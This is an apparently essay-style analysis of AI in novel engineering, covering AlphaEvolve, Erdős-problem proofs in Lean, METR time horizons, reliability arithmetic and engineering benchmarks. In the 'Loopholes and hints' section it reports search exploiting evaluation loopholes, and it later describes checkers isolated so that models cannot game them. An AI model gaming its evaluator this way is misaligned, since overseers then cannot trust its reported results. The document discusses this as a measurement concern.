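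These cases had checkers of different quality. Engineers could formally verify that the new circuit behaved like the old one, and they could run the code for the calculations and time it. The rule for assigning jobs was scored by a simulator that used records of past workloads, according to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026). Of the simulator-scored systems the survey compares, only AlphaEvolve has reported use in production. The simulator was good enough because next month's jobs mostly resemble last month's, but it would be less reliable for a data center with an unfamiliar kind of workload.

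Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further results. The system cut by 20 percent the amount of data that one of Google's databases writes to storage for each request. In two days, it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also suggested circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor that had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones, and physicists used these circuits in experiments on the processor.

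Power grid operators have to choose how much each generator produces without overloading any line. A neural network that proposes such plans found workable ones 14 percent of the time, and AlphaEvolve helped to raise this to more than 88 percent. A computer can check each plan against the equations for the grid and send the failures to a slower method, so the remaining failures cause delays rather than unsafe plans, as long as those equations describe the grid correctly.

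Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, reports that the system became generally available in July 2026, so companies outside Google can now use it. Most of its published engineering results are improvements to systems whose working principle people already understood, which is what Vincenti calls normal design. These results are strong evidence that search can outdo specialists at normal design, but much weaker evidence about radical design.

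Novikov and colleagues state that AlphaEvolve's main restriction is that it needs automatic evaluation, which rules out tasks that require manual experiments. It could optimize the valve body's shape in a simulator, but it could not find out whether the propellant attacks the seal unless somebody connected it to a laboratory.

### Loopholes and hints

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider test of AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. The search matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on some.

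They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluation instead of real solutions. In some problems, a quantity has to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it only at a finite number of points, so the search could find a solution that was positive at those points and negative between them. Similarly, a valve design could pass a simulator that tests only pressure surges lasting 5 and 10 milliseconds, but shake itself apart in a surge lasting 7 milliseconds.

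The form of the score also mattered. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with the more obvious count of those that touch. The distance score improves as the cylinders get closer, and this partial credit lets the search proceed in steps.

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive LLM with one that cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many attempts, but repeated runs with it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem about sets of points in a finite grid, more attempts did not make up for the cheap model's lower quality, and it never found the most elaborate constructions in the runs they tried.

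A hint could make a large difference. In one version of the grid problem, the aim was to leave out as many points as possible while keeping a certain property. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points roughly proportional to q log q, where q is the width of the grid. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It soon found constructions with that rate of growth, and eventually some that matched the best known one. For a grid 10,000 points wide, q^1.5 is a million and q log q is about 92,000, a considerable difference even though the second figure omits an unknown constant. AlphaEvolve could find the better constructions, but it needed someone to tell it that they existed. Nobody could give such a hint for an unprecedented valve, because nobody knows what is possible.

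AlphaEvolve also always did better when its user was an expert on the problem. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but getting the goal right could take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering hidden constraints and the scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

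### Open problems with an exact checker

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) shows how far generate-and-check can go when the checker makes practically no mistakes. It reports the results of five AI models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, selected the 68 from about 650 that were still open in August 2026 because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

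To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. To prevent models from exploiting the checker, Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026) ran it in a separate environment that the model couldn't alter, required a proof of exactly the right statement, and rejected any extra assumptions. Here, f (defined above) is almost zero, so even a success that came once in a million attempts would be usable.

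GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and various setups, at a total cost of more than $220,000. This raised the number of problems Astra had solved at least once to 5, leaving 63 (93 percent) unsolved.

The additional attempts also show that success rates varied widely between problems. Astra solved one of the five problems in 6 out of 6 attempts, another in 4 out of 4, and the other three in 2 out of 4, 1 out of 3 and 1 out of 3. It made 172 attempts on the remaining 63 problems and solved none, so its average success rate on those is probably below about 1.7 percent per attempt, but it could be 1 in 1,000 or zero. At 1 in 1,000, another thousand attempts at $300 each would have about a 63 percent chance of solving a typical problem, for a total of $300,000.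 Nobody can know in advance whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or zero, and if it is zero, the extra attempts would solve nothing.

The unsolved problems are not all evidence of a limit in mathematical ability, because the models also had to write their proofs in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem with a proof that took up 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore have found the right idea for an unsolved problem, but the money for the attempt could have run out before it finished the Lean proof.

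The record has also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them by proofs from a collection of more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements of such successes often omit the number of failed attempts and the cost, so they are much better evidence of what AI can do than of how reliably it can do it.

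These problems had no existing solutions for a model to learn from. Bloom also chose them partly because solving them would probably require important new ideas, though he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method. The results therefore show that what a system does during a task can take it beyond the solutions in its training data, but not how often this can happen.

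Even an exact checker verifies only what somebody wrote down. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, about an earlier set of OpenAI's proofs, that a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Similarly, a valve can meet every written requirement and still fail because none of them covered an impurity in the propellant. In mathematics a computer can do all the rest of the checking, but it can't do that for the valve's seal.

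### Learning the rules by acting

A system can also learn during a task by trying things and watching what happens. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. Knowledge of other games may help, but the player has to learn the rules of each particular game by playing it.

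The foundation's published scores rose from 0.5 percent for the best AI model at the release to 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages the record of what it has done. The first score came from a standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models because it doesn't depend on who made them. The second harness had features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record. The model was the same in both, so much of its ability to learn from its own moves depended on how the harness handled its memory.

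The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence. For premise 3, the scores are good evidence that a system with fixed parameters can work out unfamiliar rules by experimenting. But a game responds at once, a wrong move does very little harm, and somebody designed the rules so that people could discover them. The seal takes a week to respond, and a mistake with the propellant can destroy the test stand.

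### Whether knowledge can replace practice

AlphaEvolve and the game-playing systems rely on many attempts. People who expect AI to build machines that nobody can build today often think a sufficiently capable system would need few attempts or none. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defends this view in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*.

He treats practical skill as a collection of rules of thumb, each of the form "in this environment, with this goal, this action tends to work". Whether such a rule is true depends only on the environment's structure and the goal. Somebody who knows both can therefore derive the rule, and practice would add no information. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see, without playing a game, that the center is a good first move, because more winning lines pass through it than through any other square.

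Ruthenis accepts that practice is usually the easiest way to learn an environment's structure, and that trained reflexes beat slow reasoning in a fight. He thinks this leads people to mistake a convenient method for the only one. He argues that practice can't be the only method, because people have had some success in areas where failure kills whoever is practicing.

Readers objected that he had assumed the point in dispute. His argument starts with the structure already known, but people who insist on experience mostly think it is needed to learn that structure. A new propellant has no complete set of written rules like the one for tic-tac-toe. One reader also noted that he gave no example of a major technology developed without trial and error.

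Another reader illustrated the objection with an unknown pinball machine whose table has slight bumps and whose bumpers have worn unevenly. An expert might need thousands of games to master it. A superintelligent system would need far fewer, since it could roll the ball across every part of the table, hit each bumper from a few angles, and calculate the rest. It could even scan the table with sensors and play no practice games. But if it has only a photograph, it can't play at an expert level on the first try, because the photograph doesn't contain the information it needs. This is the situation in the impossibility theorem of Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors, in which the available data fit two worlds equally well.

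### Chaos and the cost of simulation

Even a full scan of the table would not let anyone predict a game of pinball for long. The same reader cited a calculation of this limit by Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts. The ball's motion is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. If each bounce off a round bumper multiplies the error in the ball's position by 5, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about 16 millimetres after six bounces, enough to miss the next bumper. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. An initial error the size of an atom would ruin the prediction after about twelve bounces.

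Heninger concludes that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence, but engineers rarely have to predict a chaotic system in detail. A good pinball player copes with chaos by keeping the ball where the flippers can control it. Nobody can predict each eddy in the turbulent flow through a rocket valve, but engineers can usually predict the average pressure loss, and they can add a damper if the fluctuations shake the valve. Chaos becomes a serious obstacle when a rare fluctuation decides whether the design fails, or when even the averages are hard to predict.

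The amount of computation required is a more general problem for simulation. An exact quantum calculation of n interacting particles, each with only two possible states, has to keep track of up to 2^n numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10^15, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small piece of rubber contains far more than 300 particles. The critic argued that building and measuring a large system at this scale takes fewer resources than simulating it.

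Engineers therefore use approximations, which take far less computation but leave something out. The most common one in chemistry, density functional theory, handles the weak attractions between molecules poorly in its basic forms, and those attractions help determine whether a liquid makes rubber swell. Corrections exist, but somebody has to know to use them for the rubber and check that they work. Another reader made this point about models in general, arguing that Newton's laws predict the orbits of planets without quantum mechanics, but that finding an equally convenient model for a rocket engine takes experiments.

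### Ruthenis's replies

Ruthenis conceded that he should have discussed how a reasoner learns the hidden structure of an environment. He argued that the experiments don't have to resemble the final product. Somebody could get a rocket right on the first try after small experiments on combustion, materials and flow. He said this is possible, but engineers rarely do it because it costs too much. For the valve, this would mean soaking rubber samples and measuring how the propellant reacts to pressure before building any valve.

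This works as long as the small experiments include every effect that matters. Whittle's engineers could have tested a compressor, a burner and a turbine separately and still not expected fuel to collect inside the assembled engine. Somebody who thought of this could have tested for it cheaply, so a better reasoner might have avoided the surprise. But a system can't be certain it has thought of everything, which is why engineers also test the whole machine.

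One critic argued that people can only know physical quantities to a limited precision. Ruthenis replied that if a technology needs more precision than the world allows, trial and error can't produce it either. This reply is too hasty, because trial and error can find a working object without anyone knowing why it works. A factory can make a hundred valves with tiny, uncontrolled differences, test them all, and keep the ten that don't leak.

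Ruthenis's strongest example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It largely solved the problem using data that biologists already had, so the answer must have been in those data, although people had not managed to extract it. He suspects that the same may be true of molecular machines, because the laws of physics are simple and affect everything anyone has ever measured.

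AlphaFold shows that people can sometimes make progress without new experiments. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and it replaced many later experiments because the earlier ones covered the same kind of molecule. No such archive exists for a new propellant. One of the critics raised drug development as a less favorable comparison. Programs that screen molecules have improved the odds, but most candidate drugs still fail, many of them in animals, because nobody can simulate a whole body in enough detail.

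The two sides nearly agree about the pinball table. Ruthenis said that practice is unnecessary if sensors can reveal the table's structure, and the critic had already proposed the sensors. Both positions still require some measurement of that table, or of something that reliably indicates what it is like. The critic concluded that intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, but not to zero.

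### How many fewer experiments

The remaining disagreement is about how much a superintelligent system would speed up research. The critic frames it as whether such a system would compress 500 years of research into 5 weeks, a speedup of more than 5,000-fold, or into 50 years, a tenfold speedup.

Most measured savings are in software. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a program that chooses which candidates to evaluate fully in a search like AlphaEvolve's, and revises its strategy as results come in. It matched the performance of existing methods with 59 to 82 percent fewer full evaluations. The tasks involved code, and the program was compared with other automatic methods, not human engineers, so these figures can't be applied to valves.

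Arithmetic limits how many tests good reasoning can save. Suppose a seal has failed and there are 1,000 equally likely explanations. An engineer who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. One who can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations will need ten. If each test gives only a yes or a no, even a highly intelligent reasoner can't average noticeably fewer than ten unless it already knows something that makes some explanations more likely than others. Better instruments can also reduce the number of tests, because measuring how much the rubber swelled, and where, provides more information than checking whether the seal leaked.

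The 50-fold saving in this example comes from tests that bear on many explanations at once, and it disappears when each test covers only one case. Suppose 1,000 suppliers each use an undisclosed additive that determines whether the rubber survives. Testing one supplier's rubber then gives no information about the next, so a brilliant designer would have to test about as many as a mediocre one. Neither would need to test all 1,000, though. If one rubber in 20 survives, they will find one after about 20 tests on average, and they can soak all 20 samples in the same week.

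Time is harder to save when a single test is slow. If the valve has to hold propellant for a year before launch, the direct test takes a year. Engineers often shorten such tests by heating the sample. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed with each 10 °C rise, so at 50 °C above the normal temperature a year of aging takes about 11 days. This assumes that the same reaction does the damage at both temperatures. A system that understood the chemistry well could judge when this assumption is safe, and might devise a new, faster test. If heating starts a different reaction, the 11-day result is misleading, and the engineers may have to run the full one-year test.

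## How reliable superhuman engineering has to be

Designing a rocket valve takes hundreds of decisions, and one wrong decision can ruin the valve. This is the simplest reason to accept premise 4, that superhuman engineering needs reliability on unfamiliar cases and not just occasional success.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of going right. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance that the project succeeds is

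0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If a project has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each step has a 99 percent chance of success, the whole project has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. For the whole project to have a 99 percent chance, each step needs about a 99.999 percent chance.

If someone checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000 per step and the project succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

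In real projects, errors are rarely independent. An engineer who misunderstands how the propellant behaves when cold may choose the wrong seal, the wrong clearances and the wrong test. Suppose the 1,000 steps form 100 groups of ten, and all the steps in a group go right or wrong together. If each group fails once in 1,000 times, each step fails as often as before, but the project succeeds 90 percent of the time even without checking.

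Shared errors make checking less effective, though. If half of the designer's errors come from beliefs the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those but catches nine in ten of the rest, the project succeeds only about 58 percent of the time. The formula also doesn't account for early mistakes causing later ones, or for later steps revealing mistakes in time to fix them.

### METR's time horizons

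The best-known measurements of how AI success rates fall on longer tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50 percent at t = h, which METR calls the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

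The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's original set of tasks. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, in May 2026.

| Model | Tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
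| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | newer | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | newer | at least 16 h | about 3 h | at most 0.19 |

The last row is the least certain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80 percent horizon for Mythos Preview as 4 hours, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the model's 50 percent horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

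One reason is that there are few long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. The newer set has 31 long tasks, but people have completed timed attempts at only five of them, and METR (2026) relied on estimates for the rest.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. This gap is central to Marcus's criticism in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a 50 percent success rate doesn't show whether AI can perform reliably, and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent.

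The tasks are also easier in some ways than engineering work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring and very few "punishing" tasks. An agent that writes faulty code can usually run it, read the error message and try again, but a team that floods a test stand with propellant may destroy the stand.

Naam compares the horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. He finds that models reach 80 percent success there only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

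### A constant rate of failure

A simple model of why success falls with length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50 percent horizon h is the agent's half-life. If the agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. We would expect this if a long task were a chain of small ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task.

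The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80 percent,

h₈₀ = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

The 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of the half-life, and the 99.9 percent horizon is about 1/693. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes.

The measured time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, was 15 minutes, fairly close to the predicted 19. For Opus 4.5 it was 27 minutes, much further from the predicted 93. For Opus 4.6 it was about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with a prediction of nearly 4 hours, and for Mythos Preview it was 3 or 4 hours, compared with a prediction of at least 5. All four models therefore do worse on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply from their performance on long ones.

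### Why the measured gap is larger

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every AI model had a falling rate. With the typical decline Hamilton found, the 80 percent horizon would be about 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, which is closer to the measurements.

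But uneven difficulty can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its success rate reaches 80 percent at about 40 minutes and 50 percent at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The failure rate seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task, because the agent fails most of the difficult tasks early and its successes at longer lengths come mainly from the easy ones.

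In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that METR's curve alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. A mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Because this holds for each task, it also holds for the average, however much the tasks differ. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50 percent horizon, the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. It should be shorter if the failure rate falls during a task, and longer if the rate rises.

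Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the leading models, the typical task length at which both runs succeeded was the ordinary horizon divided by about 1.3 or 1.4 instead of 2, which suggests a rising rate. This result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and it disappears for the newer tasks if one uses only those that people have timed. It could also mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing.

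METR's way of fitting the curve also widens the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

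Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR tried to correct for them and got about 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes for Opus 4.6, which raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.17. METR considers the correction very uncertain.

So the fit probably explains part of the gap, but a ratio of 0.17 is still well below Ord's 0.32. There is direct evidence that uneven difficulty explains much of the rest. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs across 26 models and found that a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. They would expect 60 percent if success depended only on task length and runs were independent.

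They also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. If a model's success rate is close to 80 percent across that range, a slight improvement can move its 80 percent horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of the range, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

This unevenness matters to an engineer because running a model again helps only when its failures vary from run to run.

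### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software work until 2022, calls the path to high reliability a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. He said each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, whether it is going from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

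Ord's first model gives a similar rule. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally estimated, each additional nine of reliability at a given task length takes about two years. If they double every four months, it takes about 13 months. Both figures assume a constant failure rate, and estimates for very high reliability are the least certain. Ord later pointed out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

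Karpathy's rule that each nine takes a constant amount of work is optimistic for a heavy-tailed task. If the probability of each kind of case falls with the square of its rank, a learner that has to see every kind needs 100 times as much data for each additional nine. The rule can hold for such a task only if developers find a better way to cover rare cases than waiting for them to occur, or if data become much cheaper to collect.

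How reliable a product needs to be varies enormously. In the discussion of Wentworth's *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, the reader who proposed a reliability threshold gave several reasons for having one. Some failures are too dangerous to accept. Others are tolerable once but not at scale, such as a car breaking down every 10,000 miles. And people can't easily build on a component that sometimes fails. The reader wouldn't use Google Docs if it had a 0.1 percent chance of losing his work. Many tools for sketching early designs don't have to be that reliable.

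The threshold also applies to the finished product, not to each proposal. A program that suggests valve shapes to a simulator can be wrong 99 times in 100, as long as the simulator rejects the bad shapes. The valve that goes into the rocket may need to be 99.99% or 99.999% reliable.

### What human engineers achieve

People are not very reliable on long tasks either. The professionals METR hired succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. But they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would give less than 1 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, though a mixture of strong and weak participants could produce the same pattern.

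Experienced engineers have also failed badly in conditions they had not foreseen. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with an unusually narrow, shallow deck. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for wind feeding energy into a moving deck. The deck bounced from the start, and researchers at the University of Washington were testing models of it when a wind of about 42 miles per hour twisted the bridge apart that November.

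Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, but bridge designers had largely stopped thinking about this hazard as their calculations improved. Engineers tested the replacement bridge in a wind tunnel and gave it a wider deck with deep, open trusses that let air through. It opened in 1950, and wind tunnel tests became routine for long bridges.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its makers had tested it, but in January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. Engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

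Investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized the cabin to imitate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, when a crack spread from the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights. Yet de Havilland had pressurized a test section of the cabin more than 15,000 times. Its engineers had first tested that section's strength at about twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal at the corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers.

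De Havilland redesigned the Comet with a thicker skin and rounder windows, and the new version began transatlantic service in 1958. Manufacturers learned to test strength and fatigue on separate airframes.

These engineers were among the best in their fields, so premise 4 can't require an AI to foresee everything. A fairer standard is whether an AI produces fewer or less severe failures than the best engineers when both have the same tests. Much of the reliability of human engineering comes from those tests, outside review, and redesign after something breaks.

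### Many copies with the same blind spot

Copies of one AI model are also much more alike than human engineers are. Suppose ten companies each design a valve for the new propellant, and each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If the designers work independently, a flaw will probably affect only one company, and the chance that all ten valves are flawed is negligible. If all ten rely on the same model, they could share a blind spot, and the chance that every valve is flawed could be 1 percent. The expected number of flawed valves is the same, but in the second case there is no working alternative when the flaw appears.

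The same problem weakens review. A second copy of the model may catch slips that vary from run to run, but it will probably accept a mistake that comes from what both copies learned. The high agreement between repeated runs is consistent with this, though some of that agreement only reflects tasks that are easy or too difficult for any model. Even after giving each task its own difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra agreement between a model's runs, because one number for the model's ability and one for the task's difficulty don't fully describe how that model does on that task.

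People can share blind spots too. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which opened a year before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, had similarly shallow girders and also moved in the wind, and engineers later stiffened it. Copies of one AI model share more blind spots than people do, but companies can reduce the difference by using different models, human reviewers and physical tests. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a successful correction can reach every copy at once.

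### When low reliability is a limit

Low reliability limits what an AI can do when there is only one attempt, no adequate test and a serious loss if the design fails. A valve on a probe to the outer planets might have to open for the first time after seven years in space. Engineers can test it cold, in a vacuum and after artificial aging, but they can't reproduce the whole journey. If a designer gets such valves right 90 percent of the time and the remaining failures show up only at the end of the journey, one mission in ten is lost. Using more computing to generate extra designs doesn't help unless engineers can tell which ones will work.

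Where people can test each design and afford to fail, low reliability mainly adds cost. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the first success takes ten attempts on average. At $50,000 per test, ten tests cost $500,000, which may be less than a team of specialists would charge to reach a working design sooner. At $50 million per test, they cost $500 million, which few projects could pay. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches and reached orbit on the fourth, in 2008, when the company had almost run out of money.

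Premise 4 is therefore true of some novel engineering but not of much of the rest, and one project can include both kinds. For the rocket valve, testing a wrong guess about the seal uses up a week and a few samples of rubber, while testing a wrong guess about how the valve behaves during an engine firing may destroy a test stand. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 openings probably won't appear in either test, so engineers have to prevent faults like that before anyone can show that the design does so.

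## What AI systems have done in engineering so far

If heavy-tailed tasks and the limits of training data bound what AI can do in novel engineering, AI systems should do well on tasks with close precedents and badly on tasks without them, even when they have good tools. Researchers and hobbyists have now tried AI on enough engineering tasks that we can look for this pattern. The most important facts about each attempt are how close the nearest precedent was, what checked the result, and whether anybody built the design and found that it worked. If nobody built it, a reported success is only as reliable as the checker.

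### Design tasks with a simulator as the judge

Most early tests of LLMs in engineering were textbook questions with one right answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control systems, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog chips, robotics and signal processing. One task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many controllers would do this, so rather than compare a model's answer with a single correct one, a program extracts the design from the response, simulates it with software suited to the field, and awards up to 100 points. A design passes only if it meets every requirement. Every task is known to be solvable because it comes with a design that passes.

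Twelve versions of LLMs had three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing on 34 percent of its attempts overall, 63 percent in robotics and 24 percent in mechanical systems. No model passed any analog chip task.

The researchers then let four of the models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its score, the simulation's measurements and any error messages. By the tenth round, o3 was passing almost 60 percent of the tasks.

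Part of this gain may have come from having more attempts, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that feedback during a task can make up for what a model didn't learn in training. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once in its three original attempts, it passed 61 percent all three times. Together with its average pass rate of 34 percent, this implies that it solved between 40 and 46 percent of the tasks at least once without feedback. It would probably have solved more with ten attempts and no feedback. Feedback didn't help with the analog chips, which still failed after ten rounds.

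Guo and colleagues also classified the errors of three models, which allows a rough test of Howard's complaint that an LLM designs something superficially similar to what he asked for. The closest category is overreliance on prior knowledge, where the model applies a memorized or textbook solution without adapting it. This category accounted for 11 to 19 percent of the errors, while missing knowledge of the field and violated constraints together accounted for 55 to 67 percent. A badly adapted solution may also violate a constraint, so the error Howard describes could be more common than the 11 to 19 percent suggests, but it probably wasn't the main cause of failure.

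The tasks don't seem especially novel. Graduate students and researchers wrote them from their own knowledge and public material, and the paper cites project assignments from a university course on analog chips. The complete failure on analog chips is therefore poor evidence of a limit that applies only to unfamiliar problems.

The leaderboard on Guo and colleagues' project site dates from June 2025, but *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of late-2025 models on 92 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53 points, GPT-5.2 averaged 52 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 49. These scores include partial credit, so they can't be compared with o3's pass rate. A model could average 53 points without passing any task if it met about half the requirements of each.

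Scores varied much more by engineering field than by model. All three models scored 83 to 86 points on digital circuits but 27 to 42 on structures. Letting the models write and run code added 7 to 10 points on the 45 tasks that needed MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations. Across all 92 tasks, it made little difference, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than without it.

### Improving a design that already works

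Engineers spend much of their time improving designs that already work. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) tests AI agents on this with 47 tasks that each start from a working design. In one, the agent has to charge a battery as fast as possible without overheating it or wearing it out. The agent proposes a charging schedule, gets a score from a simulator it can't alter, and tries again until it has used up a fixed number of rounds.

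Across eight LLMs, the chance of an improvement in round n was roughly proportional to 1/n, and the size of the kth improvement to 1/k. The number of improvements therefore grows with the logarithm of n, so rounds 100 to 1,000 produce about as many improvements as rounds 10 to 100. Because later improvements are also smaller, the total gain grows even more slowly, roughly as ln(ln n). If both rules continued to hold, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 would double the number of improvements but increase the total gain by only about 70 percent of the size of the first improvement.

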